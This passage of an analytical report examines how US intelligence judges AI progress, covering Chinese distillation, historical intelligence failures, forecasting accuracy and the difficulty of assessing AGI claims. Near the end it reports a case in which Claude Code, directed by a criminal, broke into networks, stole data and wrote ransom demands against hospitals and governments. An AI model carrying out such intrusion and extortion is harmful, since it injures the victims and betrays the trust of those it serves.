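| The core of the companies' AI development | NSA, CISA and FBI | Chinese progress slows sharply and the gap keeps growing until the companies find other methods |
| The main reason the gap has narrowed | The US official who spoke to Reuters | The gap returns to something like its earlier size |
| The basis of much "apparent" progress | The House chairmen | The gap widens, though part of it was already there and hidden by good test scores |
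| One factor among several | Chan and the two people close to Chinese developers | The gap widens somewhat, and Chinese companies keep improving |

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some laboratories and expects independent ones to suffer most. Big technology companies can use their own data, such as ByteDance's videos, and China's data industry could grow to meet the rest of the demand. The independents also have less computing power to make up for the loss. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

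The think tank CNAS (2026) takes the threat more seriously and calls distillation a "strategic vulnerability" that helps China remain "an even faster follower". Without distillation, Chinese labs would still follow American ones, but they might take several months longer to match a new ability. Those months could matter a great deal if the ability is breaking into networks.

A complete cut-off would be hard to achieve. Chinese companies could keep training on the answers they have already saved. They could also learn from open-weight models, which Lambert thinks may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them (*How distillation is used today*). But if the best open-weight model is months behind the frontier, models trained on its answers will have trouble catching up with the leaders.

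Z.AI presumably couldn't query Mythos Preview freely, because the model was withheld, yet its own model reportedly caught up in about five months. This suggests that a Chinese lab can reach a new ability without distilling the model that first had it. The evidence is only partial, however, because Z.AI had allegedly taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by then, and CNAS names both GPT-5.5 and Mythos as American models with worrying cyber capabilities.

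Following the agencies' advice could provide a better test of their claim that distillation is the core of Chinese models. They recommend that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence about them and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, to make distillation less effective. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer could receive worse answers without knowing. If the defences work and Chinese models keep improving at the same speed, the claim will look wrong. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the US government announced in November that it would also further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

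## How well has US intelligence judged foreign technology before?

It may take years to learn whether the agencies are right about distillation, but historians can already check the agencies' older judgments about foreign weapons. Four of those judgments are famous failures, and they were wrong in quite different ways.

| Case | What the agencies judged | What was true | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
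| Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | First test in August 1949 | Expected progress to be too slow |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 150 ready to fire by mid-1961 (CIA) | 10–25 launchers in September 1961 | Expected progress to be too fast |
| Soviet biological weapons | An offensive program existed | It was about ten times larger than they thought | Missed the scale |
| Iraq's aluminum tubes | Parts for enriching uranium | Parts for rockets | Overruled the right specialists |

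### The Soviet bomb

In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates made its first estimate of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, predicting a date between 1950 and 1953. In July 1948, the CIA sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The Soviets tested a bomb on August 29, 1949.

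The first US estimate of when the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb missed by a few months. The second, which gave 1953, missed by almost four years. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate" as analysts worked on them. One report repeated the 1953 date five days before the test, and another repeated it after the test, three days before Truman announced the explosion (Burr, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*).

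The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviets were already mining poor but usable ore in the Urals. The analysts missed this because geological surveys from before the war suggested the Soviets had little uranium of their own, and the United States and Britain had taken control of most high-grade ore elsewhere. The Soviets also had German scientists and American secrets, and they knew that a bomb would work, but the analysts assumed they would need as long as the Americans had taken to get from a first small reactor to a bomb. As late as 1950 the CIA didn't believe that spying on the American bomb project had helped the Soviets.

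The best clue came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, at least 70 times the US production rate. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, up to 60 tons of it a month. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of the calcium leaving for a known Soviet uranium plant.

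Analysts wrote in June 1947 that the calcium seemed to point to two large reactors, but they concluded that the Soviets didn't have enough uranium ore to run them. They rejected good evidence of uranium production because of a shaky estimate of the ore supply. Their earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, which they called the "absolute lower limit", was January 1950, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

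Steury suggests that the analysts, many of them physicists and engineers, may have trusted hard data more than reports from spies. The office may also have paid too little attention to the bomb, since none of its roughly 80 estimates from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to it.

### The missile gap

By 1960 the agencies were making the opposite mistake, overestimating Soviet missile forces. Politicians were warning of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a top-secret memorandum, lists each agency's forecast from a year earlier of how many of these missiles would be on launchers.

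| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimates of the true number | 10–25 (September 1961) | 105–120 (October 1963) |

US intelligence agencies had a fair idea of the Soviet Union's ability to build missiles but a poor idea of its plans. Analysts assumed that the Soviets were steadily deploying their first type of long-range missile. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome weapons and wait for a smaller design. Soviet boasting helped hide that decision.

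The agencies then corrected themselves within months. In June 1961 their official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet long-range missile launchers. By September they had much better evidence, largely photographs from the first American spy satellites, and could positively identify launch sites for the first time. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified text of the new estimate, put the number at 10 to 25 and forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963.

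The Estimate gives enough detail to reconstruct the forecast. Each launch complex would have eight launchers. The high figure assumed 25 launchers already working, eight complexes under construction and four more starting by the end of the year. The low figure assumed ten launchers, six complexes and two more:

High: 25 + (8 + 4) × 8 = 121

Low: 10 + (6 + 2) × 8 = 74

An official who doubted the forecast could see which assumption to question. An estimate published by the State Department put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963. That was within the forecast range, but the agencies that made the forecast had also done the counting.

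The Air Force had dissented from the September Estimate because it thought the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, which was much too high. A year earlier, the Air Force's estimate had also been too high and above the CIA's, while the Army's and Navy's had been below the CIA's and much closer to the truth. Recording dissent is useful, but readers can't tell from it which side to believe.

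The improvement didn't last. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, the Estimates of the 1960s generally underestimated future Soviet forces, because analysts did not recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. The forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they extended.

### The germ laboratories

American agencies detected part of the Soviet biological weapons program. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet from the 1980s, accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive program in violation of the treaty banning such weapons. But in 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected and revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A second defector, Ken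 Alibek, provided more details in 1992.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) notes that an unknown number of CIA reports on the program are still secret, which makes it hard to reconstruct the agencies' mistake in detail. The agencies had difficulty judging the program partly because much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. A laboratory that prepares germs for weapons can look much like a vaccine laboratory from outside.

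Defectors from a secret weapons program may know little about the high-level decisions behind it. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about such decisions. They could describe the research, but not the discussions in which Soviet leaders had decided to fund it.

The agencies still struggled to assess biological weapons programs long after the Cold War. In October 2002 they had "high confidence" that Iraq had an active program, but investigators later found no direct evidence of one. At about the same time, they were unaware of how ambitious al-Qa'ida's biological work in Afghanistan had been. *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, a chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report, attributes these failures to untested assumptions,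 weak collection and poor contact with outside scientists. An analyst studying a foreign nuclear program could consult thousands of Americans who worked on such programs. Analysts of biological programs had no active weapons makers to consult because the United States had ended its own offensive program 35 years earlier.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy a huge number of high-strength aluminum tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the form needed for a bomb. The Energy Department's specialists thought the tubes were for small artillery rockets.

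Whether the aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy were for centrifuges or rockets was mainly a technical question, and the agencies had most of what they needed to answer it. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about rockets that used tubes of the same alloy and dimensions, and the Energy Department had described those rocket tubes in detail in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, called rocket use "highly unlikely", and its two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rockets.

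A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided what Iraq's aluminum tubes were for.

The Energy Department accepted that the tubes could work in centrifuges, but only badly. A centrifuge made from one would do a quarter or a fifth of the work of the prototype Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. No country seeking nuclear weapons had ever run so many centrifuges.

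In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The CIA believed Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images agreed, and only the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. After the invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the program in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) criticised the assessment process for letting weak evidence dominate strong evidence.

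An earlier failure helps explain why. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear bomb until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. They didn't want to be fooled again, so when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA took this for a cover story. Even evidence against the CIA's theory then seemed to support it.

The Energy Department was also partly wrong. It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on other thin evidence, including reports of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. One of its analysts later admitted that the department hadn't wanted to say before the war that there was no such program. The State Department's intelligence bureau had no centrifuge laboratory, but it came closest to the truth because it accepted the technical case that the tubes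 were poorly suited to centrifuges and found the remaining evidence too weak.

### Scoring ordinary forecasts

People remember these cases because the agencies got them so wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often intelligence is right. Mandel and Barnes (2014) provide much better evidence in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts had given each forecast a number, such as 9 out of 10 for "almost certain". Experts from outside the analysts' unit then determined what had happened.

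The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The analysts averaged 0.074, which breaks down into three parts:

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

A forecaster who gave the events' overall frequency as the probability every time would score 0.240. The analysts improved on this by 0.182 because they could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't. They lost 0.016 because their percentages didn't quite match how often the events occurred. Their forecasts explained about 76% of the variation in outcomes (0.182 divided by 0.240). In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political experts explained about 20%.

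In 94% of the forecasts, the outcome the analysts considered more likely was the one that occurred. Their main fault was too little confidence, especially on difficult and important questions. When Mandel and Barnes moved the forecasts further from 50%, for instance by changing 75% to 90%, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened fell from about 13 percentage points to under 5.

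These results may not apply to AI. The forecasts extended at most about a year ahead, and many concerned familiar questions, such as whether a country would start a war within six months. The researchers also had to leave out many vague forecasts. In 16% of cases, analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" with no number, and about a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too imprecise to tell whether they had come true. ODNI's 2026 passage on AI would be hard to score for the same reason.

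*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger follow-up, again found accurate but underconfident forecasts, and no sign that easy topics explained the result. Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts they started with.

US agencies have no comparable public score. Mandel and Irwin write in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how good they are.

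The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored forecasting tournaments in which members of the public put probabilities on world events. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. The participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the average person. The most accurate forecasters became known as "superforecasters". The tournaments tested ways of forecasting, such as working in teams, which made people more accurate. They didn't measure how accurate the agencies' own forecasts are.

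Researchers took 764,448 numerical forecasts and rounded them to broader categories, as an analyst does when writing "likely" instead of 70%. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, even for events more than a few months away. ODNI's "likely" covers both a 57% chance and a 78% chance, so an analyst who can tell the two apart has no standard words for the difference.

### When the subject is AI

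Superforecasters have done much worse on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% the following September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics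 was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

These misses were related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. The Canadian analysts forecast events in many countries, so they were less likely to make the same mistake everywhere.

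Other evidence suggests that AI progress can be forecast with some accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecasts for that year were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Underestimating those skills is a problem for agencies that have to defend networks. According to Todd, forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

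Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted how several measures of AI would change during 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, found that these measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

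### Which lessons apply to Chinese AI?

The Soviet bomb is probably the best guide to assessing foreign AI programs. The United States was trying to hold back a rival by controlling a scarce input, uranium ore, as it now does with chips, and in both cases analysts judged the rival's progress by estimating its supply. If a Chinese laboratory releases a model that its known chips shouldn't have been able to train, analysts should consider whether they have missed some chips or a more efficient training method before concluding that the laboratory copied an American model. The chip shortage may still matter, as poor ore did make the Soviets' work harder.

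The Soviet case also shows why a follower can develop a technology faster than the leader did. An analyst who assumes that Chinese laboratories will take as long as OpenAI did for each step will probably forecast dates that are too late.

The missile gap is more relevant to whether China is trying to build AGI. In 1960, analysts made a reasonable guess about how much Soviet factories could produce, then assumed that Soviet leaders would run them at full capacity. Similarly, a count of China's chips can show that it has enough for an enormous training run, but not that its leaders have ordered one.

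Analysts studying AI could repeat the reasoning that misled the CIA about Iraq's aluminum tubes. Suppose a Chinese company releases a mediocre model. Analysts who believe the company is hiding a much better one could see the release as a distraction, but a good model would also seem to confirm their belief. To avoid this, they would need to decide beforehand what evidence would change their minds, such as an engineer's account of a failed training run.

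Finding the right specialists is easier for AI than it was for biological weapons, because thousands of Americans train advanced models. But many of them work for companies that compete with the Chinese laboratories being assessed, so the agencies can't simply defer to them as they should have deferred to the Energy Department on Iraq's aluminum tubes.

Satellite photographs corrected US estimates of Soviet missiles in 1961, but a similar correction would be harder for AI. Launchers stood in the open, and a new complex took at least a year and a half to build, so photographs gave plenty of warning. A satellite can show a new data centre but not how capable its models are, and a training run may take only three months. An unreleased Chinese model is more like Soviet germ research, and the best source may again be a scientist who defects. Released models are much easier to assess than any of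 the four historical cases, because analysts can test them directly.

Agencies also have to avoid overcorrecting. They overestimated Soviet forces and then underestimated them, and did the reverse with Iraq. Mandel and Barnes call the pressure that produces such swings "accountability ping-pong." After the surprise of DeepSeek and two years of forecasts that mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress, analysts may be tempted to believe every dramatic claim about Chinese AI.

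Checking forecasts against outcomes would help with this, and it is more practical for AI than it was for missiles. The agencies had to wait almost two years to check their 1961 forecast. With AI, they could predict how the next Chinese open-weight model will do on a secret test, give a probability, and check the result within months. They could also compare their forecasts with those of AI systems, which have probably caught up with superforecasters on a standard set of questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

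## Can the intelligence community judge claims about AGI?

An agency can check a forecast about the next Chinese model's test scores within months. A claim that AGI is close, or that a rival already has it, is much harder to check, because it usually combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence. US agencies could test some of these claims fairly well, but for others they would have to rely on a handful of American companies, which know the most about frontier AI and also make many of the boldest claims about it.

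### What is in an AGI claim?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power." Officials have good reason to listen to him because he runs Anthropic, but an analyst would have to break that sentence into separate claims before assigning probabilities.

| Part of the claim | In Amodei's sentence | What an analyst could do |
|---|---|---|
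| Definition | "Power" of an unstated kind | Choose a threshold that someone could observe |
| Present capability | Implied: today's models are near that point | Test the models |
| Forecast | "About to" | Give a date and a probability, and score them later |
| Strategic effect | "Almost unimaginable" power for humanity | Work out who would gain what, which no test of a model can settle |

An analyst might turn Amodei's sentence into something like "there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 an Anthropic model will finish, without help, projects that take an expert engineer a month." Amodei didn't need to be this precise in an essay. The forecast is much narrower than what he meant, but people could check whether it came true.

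Whether an analyst concludes that AGI exists can depend on the definition they use. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists several. OpenAI's charter requires systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", so an analyst would need a list of jobs and a test for each. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used $100 billion in profits as a threshold. Accountants could check that, but a company might reach it by selling advertising rather than by building more capable AI. Under a definition based on 10% growth in the world economy, analysts could confirm AGI from the statistics only long after it appeared. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed five levels in 2023, and the chatbots of the time already counted as "Emerging AGI", so an analyst using that scale could truthfully report that China has had a form of AGI for years.

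The US government made the problem worse in 2026 by adopting "super intelligence" as its term for all AI. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). Analysts now need a different term to warn the president about a machine that actually surpasses people.

Agencies could assess particular abilities instead of deciding whether a system counts as AGI. Participants in a discussion of AGI and global risk, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026), thought definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or change military outcomes. An agency with access to a model could test the first two abilities by giving the model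 and a group of human researchers the same unsolved problem, the same computers and several weeks to work.

A more specific claim would be easier to check. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation, asked senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. To check how good the programmers are, an agency would need the model itself or a source who had used it. The number of programmers depends partly on how many chips the laboratory has. If a single H100 chip could run ten copies at once, a million copies would need 100,000 chips, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger. If each copy needed a whole chip, a Chinese company would need a million chips, more than a third of ChinaTalk's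 estimate for the entire country. Analysts might therefore be able to rule out a million programmers without seeing the model.

A forecast of AGI is of little use without a definition, even if the forecaster grades it later. Nathan Benaich, an investor, makes predictions for the next 12 months in his yearly *State of AI Report* and grades them a year later. Benaich counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The last of the nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction has no definition, so it is unclear how Benaich will grade it. A panel of experts and superforecasters defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Their median date was 2050. The 23-year gap between the two forecasts may reflect different definitions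 as much as different expectations.

An analyst can also adjust for who is forecasting. Superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel's forecast of 2050. Todd suggested reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. By the same rule, an analyst would read a laboratory head's forecast of AGI in two years as two to six years. But Todd based the rule on a year and a half of forecasts, many of them about test scores and revenue, so it may not hold for something as ill-defined as AGI.

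Analysts most need knowledge from outside AI when they assess the strategic effect. Mitre told the senators that in military history, adopting a new technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first. An analyst would therefore need to know whether Chinese officers trust new software and whether their networks can run it. Mitre also warned that states might act on what they think a rival can do. If Xi Jinping believed an exaggerated American claim about AGI, China might take dangerous steps to catch up or to stop the United States. The agencies should therefore find out what Chinese leaders make of statements like Amodei's, whether or not those statements are true. This is ordinary intelligence work and requires no expertise in training models.

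### What officials have said about AGI

The clearest public judgment from an intelligence official is more than two years old. John Beieler, then the chief AI officer at ODNI, told The Washington Times (2024) in July 2024 that no one was close to producing AGI. He also said, "We don’t have a really good, consistent way of measuring the performance of models". Some models were good at programming but struggled to answer questions, and for others it was the reverse.

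The two statements are compatible, since someone can judge that AGI is far off without being able to measure how far. But being unable to measure the distance becomes a serious problem as AGI gets closer. Beieler wanted a "much more robust" research effort to characterise models, partly so that the agencies would know which ones to use. He also said the intelligence community saw advances in AI as more of an opportunity than a threat.

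Later statements have been vaguer. Michael Ellis of the CIA called the timing of AGI "still unclear" in 2025, and the annual threat assessments don't give a date or a probability. Outsiders therefore can't compare the agencies' record on AGI with that of the companies or the superforecasters, though the agencies may have a view they haven't published.

Individual officials have given estimates on a related question, whether humans will lose control of AI. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked at the Defense Department. A 10% chance is "very unlikely" on ODNI's scale, but few officials would ignore a 10% chance of nuclear war. The survey measures personal opinion, though, and people who worry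 about AI may have been more likely to answer.

CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) welcomed the absence of the term "AGI" from the White House's AI Action Plan, calling it arbitrary and irrelevant to the main questions about how to develop and use AI. Avoiding the term is sensible, and participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion wanted something similar, but it would be a mistake to drop the underlying question too. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Before paying for one, a president would want to know whether anyone can build AGI and whether China is about to.

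### Do the agencies have enough experts?

An agency that wants to judge a technical claim for itself needs people who understand the technology, computers to test it on, and access to the models and their developers. Most personnel figures are secret, so outsiders don't know how many intelligence officers have trained a large model.

Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, argued that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules leave the government unable to compete with industry. This might keep the number of AI experts in government small. The prospect of having to sell valuable shares in an AI company could deter even a researcher who doesn't mind the lower salary. Mahmood proposed a special hiring process for highly qualified AI experts and a part-time reserve. Reservists would stay up to date, but they might also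 work for a company whose claims they were supposed to check.

Mahmood was writing about the whole government. Intelligence agencies can offer recruits access to unusually interesting secrets, but they also have to give each one a security clearance. On CAISI's scale, the best American models' odds of solving a task rose about 14-fold in eight months. If hiring and clearing a specialist took a year, part of what the specialist knew about frontier models would be out of date by the first day of work.

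The think tanks that have examined the problem mostly agree that industry is ahead. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Intelligence Innovation* (2024) urged the agencies to find new ways of reaching American talent, tools and technology. A passage quoted in Axios' *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel* (2024) warned that the intelligence community risked "surprise, intelligence failure, and even an attrition of its importance". That warning was mainly about failing to use AI to analyze the large volume of available data. An agency could follow the advice and still be unable to tell whether a Chinese laboratory had automated its research.

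CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) concluded that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". It also argued that the companies lack the national security expertise, and the commercial incentive, to manage the risks themselves. So neither side can judge an AGI claim alone, because intelligence analysts may not know whether the model works and the companies' engineers may not know what it would mean for a war over Taiwan.

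In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall said there was no technical certainty about the range of possible futures, only the assessment of "the very people who are building these systems". Beall thought it would be foolish to dismiss their warnings. That may be so, but these people are also raising money on the promise of what they will build, and the government has no other group of comparable size to ask for a second opinion.

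Hannas and colleagues at CSET wrote in May 2025 that neither the United States nor its allies had a "reliable system" for following Chinese AI. They consider this one of the lessons of DeepSeek's success. They also believe that American knowledge of Chinese technology falls far short of China's knowledge of foreign science.

Hannas came from the CIA, so he knows what such a system looked like from the inside. But the only support cited for the sentence is a paper that he and Chang wrote in January 2021, nine months before the CIA announced its China and technology centers. Hannas and Chang also build tracking systems themselves, and they describe their call for more resources as a "standing plea". Even if they knew what the agencies had learned in secret, they couldn't have published it. Their criticism is still believable, mainly because Ellis admitted that same summer that the agencies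 hadn't historically watched technological targets well enough. It applies best to open sources, and it predates the White House's order to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

### The case that expertise is growing

The government has gained a good deal of access since then, because Trump's June 2026 executive order lets companies submit unreleased models for testing. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) called the order a significant shift in how the government approaches frontier AI. CAISI has also shown that a small civilian office can publish a detailed comparison of Chinese and American models. An intelligence agency can read those results instead of repeating the work.

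Many people also seem to want to do this kind of work. The Federation had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 fellowships. Most of them may be better at policy than at training models, and the fellows will work at a nonprofit. But an agency that hired just 1% of them would gain 37 people who had thought about AI safety.

An agency that can call on outside contractors and the national laboratories might not need hundreds of specialists. A dozen good ones with access to the right model could probably tell whether the model can do a month of research on its own. Having specialists isn't enough, though. In 2002 the government had the right ones to assess Iraq's aluminium tubes, but most agencies overruled them.

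Agencies have mostly become better at testing finished models, above all for their ability to hack. Such tests help them judge claims about present capability, but help much less with a claim that AGI will arrive in two years or that a Chinese laboratory has a system nobody outside has seen. One fellow at the Federation has a project on adding independent assessment to the June order and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which suggests that at least some supporters find the current arrangement incomplete.

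### The trouble with studying American companies

Most frontier AI development happens in the United States, where US foreign intelligence agencies have the least freedom to collect information. Executive Order 12333, which has set the basic rules for intelligence work since 1981, generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" and limits what agencies can collect about it. They can use what the company publishes or agrees to share, but they can't simply recruit a source inside OpenAI to find out how good its next model is.

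There are good reasons for limits on domestic spying, and few Americans would want the CIA to spy on their employers. But under these limits, US agencies could lawfully learn more about a secret model in Beijing than about one in San Francisco, and they would then have trouble interpreting what they found. Suppose the NSA intercepts a description of a new Chinese training method. To tell whether it is a breakthrough or something Anthropic tried and abandoned a year ago, analysts would need information that only Anthropic has.

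The agencies can ask AI companies about their claims. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* describes two-way sharing between companies and the government as well established, at least for threats from hackers, though some intelligence is too sensitive to give to a company. A company may be just as reluctant to explain its best methods to the government. CNAS's 2025 study found that voluntary sharing already faced hurdles and would probably become inadequate as companies had more to lose by being open. It recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case voluntary sharing failed.

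For now, public information can help analysts judge claims about AGI. If a laboratory's models were doing much of its research, its work would probably speed up. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This is weak evidence of automation, because more chips and staff would also speed up the work.

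*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes a council where technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet senior intelligence officials every week. They would discuss incidents, near misses and new abilities, along with intelligence about Chinese models. The council would combine the companies' understanding of the models with the officials' access to classified information. It would also give a few companies a regular chance to influence how the government sees their competitors.

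Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves their interests. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". A company that wants government contracts or lighter regulation benefits if officials believe China is close to AGI. The company may also be right about China, so officials need a way to check its claims without relying on another American AI company.

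### The extortion case

Tulsi Gabbard's Senate testimony in March 2026 shows how hard it is to tell where an agency's knowledge of AI comes from. She gave one example of hackers using AI, in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort money from governments, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions. She did not name the actors or the tool.

The details closely match a case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August. A criminal had used Claude Code to find vulnerable networks, break into them and steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included governments, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much each victim could pay, then wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in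 Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Gabbard didn't mention Anthropic, so the connection is an inference, but two such operations are unlikely to have had the same unusual list of victims in the same month.

If it was the same case, the agencies' public example contained nothing that Anthropic hadn't published seven months earlier. The agencies may have had no better evidence, or they may have chosen a public case because it revealed no secrets and kept stronger cases for the closed session. Anthropic had shared technical details with "key partners", so the government could have investigated the case itself.

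Some reliance on Anthropic was probably unavoidable. A hospital's records can show that somebody broke in, but they may not show whether a person or Claude chose the next command. Anthropic had the conversations. Its account is also more believable because it had a reason to keep quiet about a product that had helped extort hospitals. The bigger weakness is that a company can report only the misuse it notices. If a rival looked less carefully and published nothing, an analyst who relied on company reports might wrongly conclude that criminals preferred Claude.

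In its account of the hearing, Defense One called the operation "China-run", but Gabbard named no country in either the text on ODNI's website or the transcript from CNN (2026). Anthropic described the operator only as a cybercriminal. Its simulated example of the instructions given to Claude includes a request to communicate in Russian, which doesn't prove where the operator was but certainly doesn't suggest China. The mistake may have arisen because Anthropic described a Chinese hacker in a separate case in the same report.

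Anthropic's report, Gabbard's testimony and the Defense One article may all rest on a single source about AI-aided extortion, and that source doesn't blame China. A careless analyst could count them as three separate sources, one of which blames China.

### Counting the same evidence twice

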